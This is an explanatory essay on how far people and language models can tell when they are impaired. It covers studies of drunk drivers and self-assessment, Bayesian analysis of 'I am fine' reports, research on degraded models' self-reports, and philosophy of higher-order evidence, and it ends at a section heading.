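# Can people and AI models tell when they are impaired?

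## Impairment, self-reports and the question of what they show

People often have to judge whether they are fit for a task, such as driving home after a party or treating one more patient at the end of a double shift. They make that judgement with the same brain that the alcohol or lost sleep has affected. A friend deciding whether to hand over the car keys may have little evidence except what the driver says. Psychologists have long studied how accurate such statements are. More recently, AI researchers have begun asking a similar question about language models, the programs behind chatbots, because a model's performance can also drop, and it will also produce an answer when asked whether anything is wrong.

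Drinkers can pass the legal driving limit before they realise it. In *The hazardous (mis)perception of Self-estimated Alcohol intoxication and Fitness to drivE*, Köchling, Geis and colleagues (2021) served beer or wine to 90 social drinkers and asked them to come forward when they thought they had reached the German driving limit, a breath alcohol concentration of 0.05%. On the first day, 39% of those who thought they had just reached the limit were already past it, and on the second day 53% were. Their average reading was about 0.06%, so they were not far over. But the volunteers underestimated their drunkenness more as they got drunker, and because the drinking stopped at 0.11%, the trial can't show what happens to people who go well beyond that.

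The case is hard because any impairment can also affect the drinker's report of it. Doubting one's own judgement is more puzzling than doubting someone else's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* explains, because one has to use the judgement in doubt to assess it. One of its examples is a doctor who has just settled on a diagnosis when someone points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She should presumably check her work, but her lack of sleep could affect the check too. Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, uses the example of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can affect pilots at altitude. A hypoxic pilot's reasoning can seem fine to him when it is impaired, and a pilots' magazine Elga quotes warns that he may feel surer of himself than usual.

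A self-report is often a large part of the evidence on whether the speaker is impaired, so a bystander has reason not to discard it altogether. In a blog post about dreaming, Crocker (2019) imagines a drunk man who judges that he is sober and that his companion has two heads, and ranks his judgement below the sober companion's on both points. That ranking seems right, but it only helps once somebody knows which of them is drunk.

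### The argument for believing the drinker

There is an argument that the report should still count for quite a lot:

1. People misjudge their own condition, so "I am fine" is sometimes false.
2. Large misjudgements are rarer than modest ones. Plenty of people fail to notice that they are a little slow; few fail to notice that they can hardly stand.
3. So when someone confidently says "I am fine", severe impairment is unlikely, even if mild impairment is not.

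One argument is that a person's sense of their own condition is useful even if it is imprecise, like a bathroom scale that is a kilo off. It may be too coarse to rule out mild impairment but good enough to rule out dangerous impairment. However, alcohol may well make people worse at telling how drunk they are, whereas a scale doesn't get less accurate as the person on it gets heavier. Whether the argument holds depends on how much worse people get, and we need to define some terms before we can check that.

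**Impairment** is a drop in performance below what a person or model can normally do, and **severity** is the size of that drop. A **self-report** is what the person or model says about their own condition or performance. Severity has to be measured some other way. Reporting no impairment is a **modest misjudgement** when the impairment is mild and a **large misjudgement** when it is severe. The **miss rate** is the share of subjects at a given severity who report being unimpaired.

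A miss rate is the share of people over the limit who believed they were under it. It is easy to confuse with the share of "below the limit" reports that were false, which was nine out of twelve on the first day of the German trial. Rossheim, Barry and colleagues collected data that can be used to calculate a miss rate in *Factors Associated with Self-Estimated Breath Alcohol Concentration Among Bar Patrons*. They interviewed and breath-tested 510 drinkers in a college town, 62.9% of whom were at or above the legal limit of 0.08%. Nearly a fifth of those at or above the limit believed they were below it, according to HECAOD's summary of the work, *College students may be unable to accurately estimate whether they are above*. Strictly, this is a miss rate for a legal threshold. It uses breath alcohol as a proxy for severity, and people with the same reading can differ in how badly they drive.

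Step 2 of the argument also has two readings, and only one of them is any use. Suppose 100 drivers are mildly impaired and 10 severely, and half of each group claims to be fine. That makes 50 modest misjudgements and only 5 large ones, so large misjudgements are indeed rarer. Yet the severely impaired drivers were exactly as likely to claim to be fine as the mildly impaired ones, and the claim gives no help in telling the two groups apart. For the argument to work, the miss rate itself has to fall as impairment gets worse. (How unlikely severe impairment then becomes also depends on how common it was before anyone spoke.)

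As drinkers' alcohol levels rise, their estimates can become less accurate even as fewer of them wrongly report being under a limit. The bar patrons above 0.10% tended to underestimate their level, especially those at 0.20% or more. *Impairment of cognition, risk-taking, and self-perception by alcohol* took people to 0.12% or 0.16%, and they underestimated how much they had drunk and rated themselves as much less than totally drunk, but that doesn't mean they thought they were sober. Someone at 0.20% who guesses 0.12% has made a bigger error than someone at 0.09% who guesses 0.07%, but only the second has reported being under a limit of 0.08%. The person at 0.20% would have to underestimate by more than 0.12 points to make the same mistake. The argument would fail for an impairment that harms self-assessment at least as fast as it harms performance, and hypoxia in pilots is the obvious candidate.

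### Lasting lack of skill, and lying

Research on ordinary competence comes closest to directly supporting step 2. In *Collateral Metacognitive Damage*, Nuhfer describes a study in which over a thousand students and university staff estimated their own performance. About half came within 10 percentage points of their real score, and only about 5% overestimated it by 30 points or more. The paper behind these figures, *How Random Noise and a Graphical Convention Subverted Behavioral Scientists' Explanations*, by Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues, concludes that people's self-assessments generally reflect real competence.

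This gives the argument some support, but the evidence is limited in two ways. First, the 5% is a share of everyone, including people who did well and had little room to overestimate themselves. The low scorers correspond to the severely impaired, and if all the large overestimates came from the lowest-scoring fifth, a quarter of that fifth would be badly wrong about themselves. Second, these people weren't impaired in the relevant sense. Someone who does badly on a statistics test because they have never learned statistics is performing at their normal level.

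The same goes for the best-known result in the area. In *Unskilled and unaware of it* (1999), Kruger and Dunning reported that people in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic scored on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. They proposed that these people lacked the very skill they needed to see their mistakes. The pattern is now disputed. The University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head* describes an analysis by Dawson, de Meza and colleagues that treats it as a statistical artefact and finds that the most able people are the most overconfident. Even if Kruger and Dunning are right, their explanation doesn't automatically apply to a drunk driver, who could tell good driving from bad when he was sober and has years of normal driving to compare with tonight's.

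A good experiment also measures impairment by comparing people with themselves. Garrisson, Scholey and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of alcohol intoxication on driving performance, confidence in driving ability*, had the same 17 people drive a simulator for about an hour on three occasions, once after a placebo and twice after alcohol. At an average blood alcohol of 0.07%, their weaving within the lane, measured as the standard deviation of the car's position, rose from 21.1 to 25.2 centimetres. Their confidence in how they had driven fell from 57.9 to 54.6 out of 100, a difference well within what chance could produce. With 17 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small loss of confidence. Still, these drivers had a normal level to compare with, and on average they rated their driving only slightly lower after alcohol.

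Some false reports are lies. A driver at a police checkpoint has reason to claim he's sober whatever he believes, and a crude count of misses would include him. The argument is about sincere mistakes, and some people have doubted that anyone can make these about their own experience. *Can People Be Honestly Wrong About Their Own Experiences?*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, discusses its writer's earlier claim that a person who denies feeling hungry is either telling the truth or lying. Readers had replied with examples of people who deny being hungry, wolf down a meal and then realise how hungry they had been. Performance is an easier case, because a driver can plainly be honest and wrong about how much he is weaving, even if people can't be wrong about their feelings.

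Alcohol may also change what a person is willing to call fit to drive. HealthDay's *People's Beliefs on Drunk Driving May Change When They're Drunk* (2013) reports an experiment in which University of Missouri researchers asked 82 young adults about drink-driving, once sober and once after moderate drinking. The participants' attitudes and their willingness to drink and drive shifted more than the lead researcher expected. Charlton and Starkey, whose experiment with 44 drivers appears in the Association for Psychological Science's *Drinking Socially Makes it Harder to Tell When You're Too Drunk*, found that willingness to drive often returns before driving skill does. Someone in that state may know he has been drinking and still say "I'm fit to drive" because his standard for fitness has changed. So "are you impaired?" and "would you drive?" can produce different miss rates in the same person.

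### Language models and their impairments

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which developers set by training the program on an enormous quantity of text and then mostly leave fixed. The program turns a user's question into long lists of numbers, called activations or internal signals, and passes them through a series of layers. The weights determine what each layer does to the signals, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program repeats this step to produce its whole reply, including any statements about its own condition. So here too, the self-report is produced by the same system it describes.

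Several different things could count as impairing such a program. One is **quantization**, which means storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, and which can reduce performance. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) cut the weights of four models from 16 bits each to 8 and to 4. The title borrows the medical term for patients' unawareness of their own deficits. Quantization suits this research because the experimenter knows the precision of the weights exactly. However, the number of bits is more like a dose than a measure of severity, which depends on how much worse the model then does on its tasks and may be very slight.

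**Activation steering** changes a model's internal signals while it runs, typically by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to them. The weights stay the same. The effect can look much like a neurological symptom. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers steered seven intact models towards two types of aphasia, a loss of language that can follow brain damage. For each type, at least one of two experts recognised the intended aphasia in 58% of the answers, although steering towards one of the types often just scrambled the text.

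**Fine-tuning** is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Developers routinely use it to improve models, but examples that contain wrong answers or harmful advice can make a model worse. Whether this counts as impairment depends on which ability is being judged, because a model that habitually gives dangerous advice after fine-tuning may still write and calculate as well as before.

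Overload requires no change to the model. In *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, Kutomanov (2026) had models copy out meaningless text while replacing certain words according to a list of rules. As the load grew, the models lost their place in the text, applied rules wrongly and changed words that no rule covered, and these errors followed separate patterns. The number of rules at which a model got only half the replacements right ranged from 10 to 36 across seven models. Overload has the most visible cause of the four impairments, because the long list of instructions is in the request. A drinker who can no longer feel how drunk he is can still count his drinks, and an overloaded model has similar evidence in its instructions. A quantized model usually has no such evidence of its impairment unless somebody tells it.

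The analogy with the drinker is weakest when it comes to remembering a normal state. The drinker remembers being sober, but a quantized model typically starts each conversation with no record of how it performed at full precision, so it is somewhat like the person who never had the skill. A result from Izawa and colleagues suggests how much this could matter. They trained unquantized models to recognise text written by their quantized versions. When the trained models saw texts from different versions side by side, they picked out the 4-bit one over 85% of the time. When they saw only a single text, their accuracy rose from the chance level of 33% to about 38%. These were intact models judging another model's output, so an impaired model may well find it even harder to judge its own.

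Self-reports are harder to interpret under steering, because steering can change the report along with everything else. In *Don't Ask* (2026), steering a model along the direction for a concept shifted the model's rating of its own state as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept. This shows that a rating can respond to internal signals, but not that a model will report unprompted that something is wrong, or that it can tell a disturbed state from a normal one.

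The other weak point is that copies of a model share the same weights and any blind spot in them. A miss rate from a thousand runs of one model therefore describes a single subject questioned many times, whereas a thousand drinkers are different people, some of whom notice their condition better than others. A second copy with the same fault would also be poor at spotting the impairment, though an unaltered copy might do better. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), models under moderate steering towards pain rarely named pain when researchers asked about their state, but an unsteered model recognised it in their answers. Even that check may not work for quantization, since Izawa and colleagues found almost no trace of it in the text the models wrote.

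## What a confident report of being unimpaired is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule is a formula for working out how far a piece of evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. To apply it to a driver who claims to be fine, we need the **base rate** of each level of impairment, meaning how common that level is before anyone has said anything. We also need the share of people at each level who would make the claim. For severe impairment the rule is:

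P(severe | "fine") = P(severe) × P("fine" | severe) ÷ P("fine")

The vertical bar stands for "given", and P("fine") is the share of all drivers, whatever their condition, who say they are fine.

Imagine that 1,000 drivers leave a party, of whom 700 are unimpaired, 200 are mildly impaired and 100 are severely impaired. When asked how they are, 95% of the unimpaired drivers say "I am fine", as do 50% of the mildly impaired and 5% of the severely impaired.

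| Condition | Drivers | Say "I am fine" | Share before the report | Share among those who say it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unimpaired | 700 | 665 | 70% | 86.4% |
| Mild | 200 | 100 | 20% | 13.0% |
| Severe | 100 | 5 | 10% | 0.65% |
| All | 1,000 | 770 | 100% | 100% |

Of the 770 drivers who say they are fine, only five are severely impaired. So when a driver says he is fine, the probability that he is severely impaired falls from 10% to 0.65%, while the probability that he is mildly impaired falls only from 20% to 13%. With these numbers, the argument for believing the drinker works, because his report nearly rules out severe impairment, though mild impairment remains quite possible.

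The calculation is easier with odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that the odds after hearing the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the **likelihood ratio**, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. "I am fine" is 19 times as probable from an unimpaired driver as from a severely impaired one (95% against 5%). There are 7 unimpaired drivers for every severely impaired one overall, so among drivers who say they are fine there are 7 × 19 = 133 for every severely impaired one. "I am fine" is only 1.9 times as probable from an unimpaired driver as from a mildly impaired one, so it is only weak evidence against mild impairment.

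The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the base rate, but the final probability does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives the example of a heroin test that correctly identifies 95% of users and 90% of non-users. If 3% of the population use heroin, a positive result raises the probability that a random person is a user from 3% to 22.7%, so he still probably isn't one. Similarly, a report of being fine is less reassuring where impairment is common. Suppose that 30% of the drivers leaving a bar at closing time are unimpaired, 20% are mildly impaired and 50% are severely impaired. If they answer as honestly and accurately as the people at the party, "I am fine" has the same likelihood ratio of 19, but it leaves a 6.1% chance of severe impairment, more than nine times as high as at the party.

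### Why it isn't enough for large misjudgements to be rare

Large misjudgements can be rare simply because severe impairment is rare, and in that case a report of being unimpaired is worthless as evidence. Suppose that each driver at the party is 95% likely to say he is fine, however impaired he is. Modest misjudgements (19% of all the drivers) still outnumber large ones (9.5%), but the likelihood ratio is 1, so a driver who says he is fine has a 10% chance of being severely impaired, the same as before he spoke.

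The premise can also be false when the report is informative. Suppose 35% of people are unimpaired, 5% are mildly impaired and 60% are severely impaired, and they answer like the drivers in the table. Then 3% of everyone makes a large misjudgement and only 2.5% a modest one. Yet hearing "I am fine" from someone lowers the probability that they are severely impaired from 60% to 7.7%. We therefore can't conclude much from how many people are badly wrong about themselves unless we also know how many could have been.

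The condition that the miss rate must fall with severity has a weak version and a strong one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, evidence supports a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. So "I am fine" is evidence against severe impairment as long as severely impaired drivers say it less often than everyone else does. At the party, everyone else says it 85% of the time (765 out of 900). If 80% of the severely impaired drivers said it (a miss rate of 80%), the report would still be very slightly reassuring, but at 90% it would be slightly alarming.

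The argument needs more than that, because it claims that the report counts more against severe impairment than against mild impairment. The economist Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls one observation more favourable than another if it leads to a better spread of probabilities whatever one believed beforehand. Here, that means a driver who says "I am fine" must be less likely to be too impaired than one who says "I'm not", wherever we draw the line for "too impaired". With only these two possible answers, this requires the share of people who say they are fine to fall at every step from unimpaired through mild to severe impairment.

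### When insight fails in the worst cases

Suppose severe impairment damages insight so much that 60% of severely impaired drivers say they are fine, and the other drivers answer as in the table. The probability of severe impairment after the report is then 60 out of 825, or 7.3%, down from 10%, so the weak condition holds. But the miss rate is now higher for severely impaired drivers (60%) than for less impaired ones (50%). As a result, severely impaired drivers make up one in three of all impaired drivers, but three in eight of the impaired drivers who say they are fine. If a friend already has reason to think the driver is impaired, say because he smells of drink, the friend should be a little more worried after hearing "I am fine" than before.

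An average miss rate can also hide differences between people. Suppose a fifth of the severely impaired drivers can't monitor themselves and always say they are fine, while the rest monitor themselves normally and say they are fine 5% of the time. Of the 100 severely impaired drivers, 20 + 4 = 24 claim to be fine. The likelihood ratio of no impairment to severe impairment drops from 19 to about 4, and a driver who claims to be fine has a 3% chance of being severely impaired.

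Asking for more confidence can strengthen the evidence only up to a point. The friend at the door might only let people drive if they say they are absolutely certain they are fine. A generous assumption is that 95% of unimpaired drivers would still say this, and that no severely impaired driver with working self-monitoring would. The 20 drivers whose self-monitoring has failed will say it anyway, so the likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 20 = 4.75. Requiring even more confidence can't raise the ratio further, because it only screens out people who have some sense that something is wrong. If only 60% of unimpaired drivers would claim to be absolutely certain, the ratio is 3, and the stronger claim is worse evidence than a plain "I am fine".

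Similar reversals can happen with other noisy measures. Chambers and Healy proved that people with a lower reading can be better on average than people with a higher one. *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening* (2019) applies their proof to selection by a cutoff, where raising the cutoff can lower the average quality of those who pass. Whether it does depends on the shape of the errors. But a hospital that let surgeons operate only if they rated their own alertness at ten out of ten should at least check whether the surgeons who give that answer are alert.

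### Where the miss rate might come from

So far the miss rates have been assumptions. A small model of self-assessment can show what would have to be true of people for those rates to occur.

A simple model reproduces the figures in the table. It scores no impairment as 0, mild impairment as 1 and severe impairment as 2. Each driver's sense of his impairment equals the true severity plus a random error, and he says "I am fine" if that total is below 1. The errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.61 at every level of severity. The shares who say they are fine are then 95%, 50% and 5%. So the party is what we would expect if people's errors about themselves were random and didn't get bigger with impairment. The argument for believing the drinker always holds under these assumptions, because a severely impaired person must make a much larger error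 than a mildly impaired one to feel fine.

Severely impaired drivers are more likely to miss their impairment if it also makes their feelings noisier. If their errors are twice as large as everyone else's, their miss rate is 21% instead of 5%, and if their errors are three times as large, it is 29%. Among severely impaired people, the miss rate can even stop falling as impairment gets worse, because someone who is twice as far past the line is no more likely to notice it if his errors are also twice as large.

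But however large the random errors get, fewer than half of the severely impaired drivers will feel below 1, because their average feeling is still 2. A miss rate of 60% requires a **systematic error**, one that recurs in the same direction and so doesn't average out over repeated judgements. With random errors of the original size, severely impaired drivers would have to feel like a 0.85 on average, which is slightly better than mildly impaired drivers feel. Tiredness seems unlikely to cause such a large systematic error. It seems more plausible for a condition that brings on euphoria, such as hypoxia.

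### What published models assume

Psychologists and economists have built several models of this kind, mostly to explain why people who do badly on tests overestimate themselves. These models are about ordinary competence, not impairment, but they differ on whether the errors grow as performance falls, which is the assumption that matters here.

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy model a student who starts a quiz with some expectation of her score. Afterwards she has a gut feeling about how it went, which is her true score plus a random error. They assume that this error averages zero and has the same spread whatever her score. Her best estimate lies between the expectation and the gut feeling, and she should rely more on the expectation if she believes the feeling is noisier. If she expected five out of ten and got two, she will on average guess something in between. Through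 this form of regression to the mean, people who do badly overestimate themselves on average even though they are reasoning correctly.

An expectation of being fine would have the same effect on the drivers at the party. If they gave it a weight of 30% and their feelings a weight of 70%, the miss rates would rise considerably, to 76% for mild impairment and 17% for severe impairment. But the rate would still fall with severity, and "I am fine" would still lower the chance of severe impairment from 10% to 2%. So even a finding that impaired people greatly overestimate themselves doesn't by itself refute the argument.

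*A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2021) also uses errors of a fixed size, and adds that a prediction can't go below 0 or above 100. A weak student has little room to guess too low, so he tends to guess too high. Magnus and Peresetsky tested the idea on 665 economics students in Moscow, who predicted their mark halfway through a statistics exam and earned a bonus point for getting within three marks. Their model reproduces overestimation by weak students and underestimation by strong ones without assuming that weak students lack insight.

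I would not lean too heavily on the fit, though.

The model matches the curve of average predictions only if its errors have a standard deviation of about 30 marks, but the gap between the students' predictions and their actual marks had a standard deviation of only 13. The version of the model that takes the whole spread of predictions into account has errors of about that smaller size, but matches the average curve less well among the stronger students. It still illustrates what errors of a fixed size imply. The course required at least 25 marks in its final exam. With errors of 12.5 marks, a student heading for 20 would predict 25 or more about 34% of the time, and a student heading for 10 would do so about 12% of the time, so the miss rate falls as students get weaker, as the argument requires.

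In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence in low performers*, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths tested whether low scorers misjudge their own answers more often than high scorers do. They modelled a person looking back at each answer and judging whether it was right, and compared a version where everyone has the same chance of misjudging an answer with one where that chance is higher for people with lower scores. They gave a 20-question grammar test to about 3,500 people and a logic test to about as many, and asked them to estimate their scores. The second version fitted both sets of results better, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. In the logic test, its best-fitting chance of misjudging an answer rose from 35% for someone with a perfect score to 50%, or chance level, for someone with no right answers.

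At those fitted rates, someone with 10 right answers on the logic test would on average believe that 10 were right, someone with 5 would believe that 9.6 were, and someone with none would believe that 10 were. On the grammar test the corresponding figures are 10, 9.25 and 9. So a person's impression of how the test went would hardly differ between a poor score and a terrible one, and the miss rate would level off in that range, where the argument depends on it continuing to fall.

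The data are also sparsest at the bottom of the range, because few people had extreme scores. The figures for someone with no right answers depend on Jansen and colleagues' assumption that the error rate in judging one's own answers changes linearly. They also ruled out error rates above 50% in advance, so their model could not detect people whose judgement of their answers was worse than chance.

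A very different sample gives them some support. Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, used records of 4,429 Britons born in the same week of 1970, who took 18 tests between the ages of 5 and 16 and answered questions such as whether "I am clever" applied to them. Self-assessment followed test results more closely among the abler children than among the less able. However, an earlier study by Gignac and Zajenkowski found no significant difference of this kind, so the question is still open, and "I am clever" is a much vaguer claim than an estimated score. Adamecz and colleagues also found that men tended to overestimate their ability and women to underestimate it. If men and women also differ this way when judging their fitness to drive, "I am fine" would have a different miss rate for each, and a single likelihood ratio would be wrong for both.

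It seems risky to assume that errors in self-assessment stay the same size as performance falls. Evidence from tests suggests that self-assessments are less informative among low scorers, but not that worse scorers rate themselves above better ones. Whether alcohol or lost sleep has the same effect is a separate question.

### Asking twice

The friend at the door could ask again ten minutes later. If the driver's two answers are independent, meaning that among drivers in the same condition the first answer doesn't help predict the second, the likelihood ratios multiply. Two reports of being fine would then give a ratio of 19 × 19 = 361, and the chance of severe impairment would be about 0.04%.

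Two reports from the same person on the same evening are unlikely to have independent errors. Whatever made a severely impaired driver feel fine the first time is probably still affecting them ten minutes later. In the extreme case, everyone repeats their first answer. The same five severely impaired drivers say they are fine both times, so the second report adds no evidence and the ratio stays at 19.

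Most real cases probably lie in between. In the earlier example, drivers' self-monitoring has failed in a fifth of severe cases. If that failure lasts all evening and the other errors are independent, a second report raises the ratio only from about 4.0 to 4.5. If all the errors were independent, the second report would square the ratio, to nearly 16. Repeating the question therefore helps remove random slips but does little to identify people who can't tell they are impaired.

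*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) models how a single error can affect both a person's choice and his confidence in it. Suppose he has to decide whether a pattern is moving left or right. In the model, one noisy internal signal determines his choice and another determines his confidence. The signals can be more or less noisy and more or less correlated. If they are equally noisy and perfectly correlated, they are really one signal, and he can never conclude that he has probably made a mistake, because whatever misled him into choosing "left" also makes "left" seem the better choice. His confidence is still somewhat informative, since it can be lower for close calls, but it never drops below 50%.

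In Fleming and Daw's simulations, simulated people who chose correctly about 84% of the time caught most of their errors when the confidence signal was precise and partly independent of the signal behind the choice. As the correlation between the two signals approached 1, they stopped noticing their errors, although they chose just as accurately. More noise in the confidence signal also made self-assessment worse. Asking a person repeatedly can help if the noise changes each time, but if the same error affects both the choice and the confidence signal, only a separate source of information helps.

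The model also allows for people who misjudge how noisy their own signals are. Someone who has had four drinks but assumes that what he sees and feels is as precise as usual would be consistently overconfident. I think this is the most natural explanation of how ordinary intoxication could produce a systematic error.

Fleming and Daw treat judging oneself as the same kind of calculation as judging somebody else, which suggests that an observer could provide more independent evidence. A sober friend who watches the driver walk to his car has her own evidence of his condition, and her errors are less closely tied to his. The driver's own report may also improve if he does something first, because people can learn about their condition from their actions. In an anagram experiment that Fleming and Daw discuss, people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better when they gave it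 after deciding than before. "I am fine" should therefore be worth more from a driver who has just tried to walk in a straight line than from one who hasn't left his chair. But if the drink has also affected his view of how well he walked, that view will share some of the error in his self-assessment.

### Weighing rare errors by their cost

Whether a 0.65% probability of severe impairment is small enough to ignore depends on how much harm severe impairment does. Suppose that letting a mildly impaired person drive does 1 unit of harm on average, and letting a severely impaired person drive does 50. After the report, mild impairment contributes 13% × 1 = 0.13 to the expected harm and severe impairment contributes 0.65% × 50 = 0.32. Severe impairment therefore accounts for about 70% of the expected harm, even though mild impairment is 20 times as likely. Mild impairment would contribute more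 only if severe impairment were less than 20 times as harmful.

The report is still useful, because it lowers the expected harm of driving from 5.2 to 0.45 on the same scale, a drop of more than 90%. If taking a taxi is as bad as a harm of 0.5, the report is just enough to justify driving. But if self-monitoring fails in a fifth of severe cases, the expected harm after the report is about 1.65, and the driver should take the taxi. If it fails in 60% of severe cases, the expected harm is nearly 3.8.

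So the decision depends mostly on the miss rate among severely impaired people, which is also the hardest rate to measure. Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 24% rate takes a fair number of severely impaired subjects, and experimenters have good reasons not to impair people that much. Extrapolating from milder cases, such as those in the German drinking trial, assumes that self-monitoring doesn't break down at higher levels of impairment. Because some mistakes here are so much worse than others, a small error in that assumption can reverse the decision.

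Good news about someone's condition can be a reason for more caution. *Can Good News Lead to a More Pessimistic Choice of Action?* (Bonanno, 1988) gives an example in which better prospects lead to an action that works better in bad circumstances and worse in good ones than the alternative. Something similar could happen at the party if a couple of drinks made people cheerful. Suppose 90% of mildly impaired drivers say they are fine, compared with 65% of unimpaired drivers, who are more cautious, and 5% of severely impaired ones. After a driver says "I am fine", the chance of severe impairment is below 1%, but the chance of mild impairment rises from 20% to 28%. If driving home slowly on back roads helps mildly impaired drivers a lot and severely impaired ones hardly at all, the slow route may be worth taking only after the driver says he is fine.

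## Whether you may rely on your own judgement that you are unimpaired

The driver at the party can do his friend's calculation for himself, and conclude from feeling fine that he is very unlikely to be severely impaired. But he may be drunk when he does it. Unlike his friend, he also has the experience of thinking about his condition and finding that it all makes sense. Philosophers disagree about whether he may give that experience any extra weight.

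### A pilot and a puzzle-solver

In Elga's hypoxia case, a pilot works out that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices she is flying high enough to be at risk of hypoxia. Elga argues that she should become much less confident in her answer, even if the thin air hasn't affected her and her calculation was flawless, because she now has evidence that she may have reasoned in ways she herself thinks are bad.

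The pilot's altitude is evidence about whether she has done her fuel calculations properly, not about how much fuel is in the tanks. Philosophers call evidence about the reliability of one's own reasoning **higher-order evidence**. Her gauges and maps are first-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* explains that the warning about hypoxia gives a colleague on the ground no reason to doubt his own reading of the same dials. So a worried pilot could radio him the figures and ask him to do the calculations.

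Christensen (2016), in *Disagreement, Drugs, etc*, describes a thinker, Carmen, who knows her error rate. She learns from a perfectly reliable source that exactly one of Karla and Kayla went to a party, and that either Kayla went or Layla and Lola both did. She correctly concludes that if Layla didn't go, Karla didn't either, since Kayla must have gone. Then she learns that someone had slipped her a drug that makes people get such puzzles wrong 20% of the time. When she took it before, she felt clear-headed while making mistakes. Christensen thinks she should lower her confidence in her conclusion to about 80%.

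Christensen and others conclude that Carmen has to estimate her reliability independently of the reasoning that the drug may have affected, from facts such as the strength of the drug and her record on it. If she argued that the drug hasn't affected her because she can see that the conclusion follows and that is the answer she gave, she would be relying on the reasoning in doubt. A drinker would make the same mistake by concluding, from feeling fit to drive, that their sense of their own fitness was working.

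### Matching confidence to reliability

**Calibrationism** is the view that your confidence should equal your expected reliability, which you estimate without relying on the reasoning in question. Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, explains its appeal with a pilot who concludes that she has enough fuel, then learns that people at her altitude reach the right answer only 50% of the time. Many people think she should then be 50% confident that she has enough fuel, and presumably 60% confident if the figure were 60%. Similarly, nobody would be sure of the temperature from a thermometer that is right half the time.

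The rule needs a correction for what you had reason to believe beforehand. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* applies Bayes' rule to an instrument with two possible readings. Let p be the probability of enough fuel before the calculation, and r the chance that the calculation gives the right answer, whichever answer that is. If the result is "enough", then:

P(enough fuel | result) = p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r))

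If the pilot began undecided, so that p is 50%, her final confidence is r. But suppose she was already 80% confident, perhaps because she normally fills the tanks for a trip of this length. A calculation no better than chance should leave her at 80%, and one that is right 80% of the time should take her to 94%. The correction matters for drinkers too, because someone who remembers having six drinks should start from a much higher probability of impairment than someone who remembers one.

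Christensen adds that a single figure for reliability often isn't enough. He imagines a weather forecaster who estimates a 60% chance of rain tomorrow, then learns that wishful thinking often distorts her forecasts. She is planning a picnic, so she should probably raise her estimate. Alcohol could call for a similar correction. If severe impairment damages insight so much that 60% of severely impaired drivers feel fine, feeling fine is only weak evidence that a driver is unimpaired. But feeling unfit is then eight times as likely in a severely impaired driver as in an unimpaired one (40% against 5%), so a driver who feels unfit should take that feeling very seriously.

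All of this depends on the person still being able to make the correction. Elga assumes in a footnote, for simplicity, that hypoxia doesn't interfere with the pilot's reasoning about how to respond to the news that she is hypoxic. In a real cockpit it might. She could accept the warning, decide that it applies only to weaker pilots, and fly on. This seems a good reason to choose the response in advance, with a rule such as putting on the oxygen mask above a certain altitude however well one feels. She would still have to remember the rule, but she wouldn't have to estimate her own reliability while short of oxygen.

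If the pilot had reason to distrust all of her reasoning, she would also have to distrust the reasoning that led her to that conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia article reports that philosophers have found no stable response to such a case. Calibrationism is more useful when a person doubts a particular ability, such as doing fuel calculations, and can still rely on some other ability.

### Schoenfield's dilemma

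Schoenfield asks which proposition the pilot should have this confidence in. Suppose that pilots at her altitude are right 60% of the time, and that she has misread her evidence: she concluded that she has enough fuel, but the readings support the conclusion that she doesn't. Under one version of calibrationism, she should be 60% confident that she has enough, because that is what she concluded, while under the other she should be 60% confident that she doesn't, because that is what the evidence supports.

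The first version of the rule makes it too easy to be rational. Suppose someone with an excellent record of simple reasoning about coins sees a coin land heads 100 times in a row and decides that the next toss will be tails. This is the gambler's fallacy, since 100 heads are, if anything, a reason to expect another. But her expected reliability is high, so the rule permits her to be confident in tails. The quality of her reasoning in this instance makes no difference, because the rule was meant to set that aside.

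A calibrationist might make the weaker claim that matching your reliability is necessary for a rational belief but not sufficient. Schoenfield argues that on this view, no belief is rational for a pilot who misjudged her evidence. The view also has the absurd consequence that a pilot deciding whether to turn back can work out that turning back would be rational only if her original judgement was correct, and therefore only if she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii.

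The second version doesn't make bad reasoning acceptable, but the pilot can't use it. She would have to work out what her evidence supports, and she has just learned to distrust her ability to do that. Schoenfield also shows that similar rules can make people correct twice for the same bias. Suppose a parent is 80% sure that his child will win a dance competition, then learns that he is always 20 points too confident about his children. He infers that the evidence supports 60%. If he then followed a rule to go 20 points below whatever the evidence supports, he would end up at 40%, which is too low.

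Schoenfield suggests resolving the problem by treating calibrationism as a principle of reasoning, meaning advice about what to do next from where you are. Someone assessing the pilot from outside can instead ask what belief her evidence supported all along, and the answer can differ from that advice without contradicting it. Schoenfield acknowledges that this is only a sketch, but it suits the driver, who needs advice he can follow without first knowing whether he is drunk.

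### Staying confident after reasoning correctly

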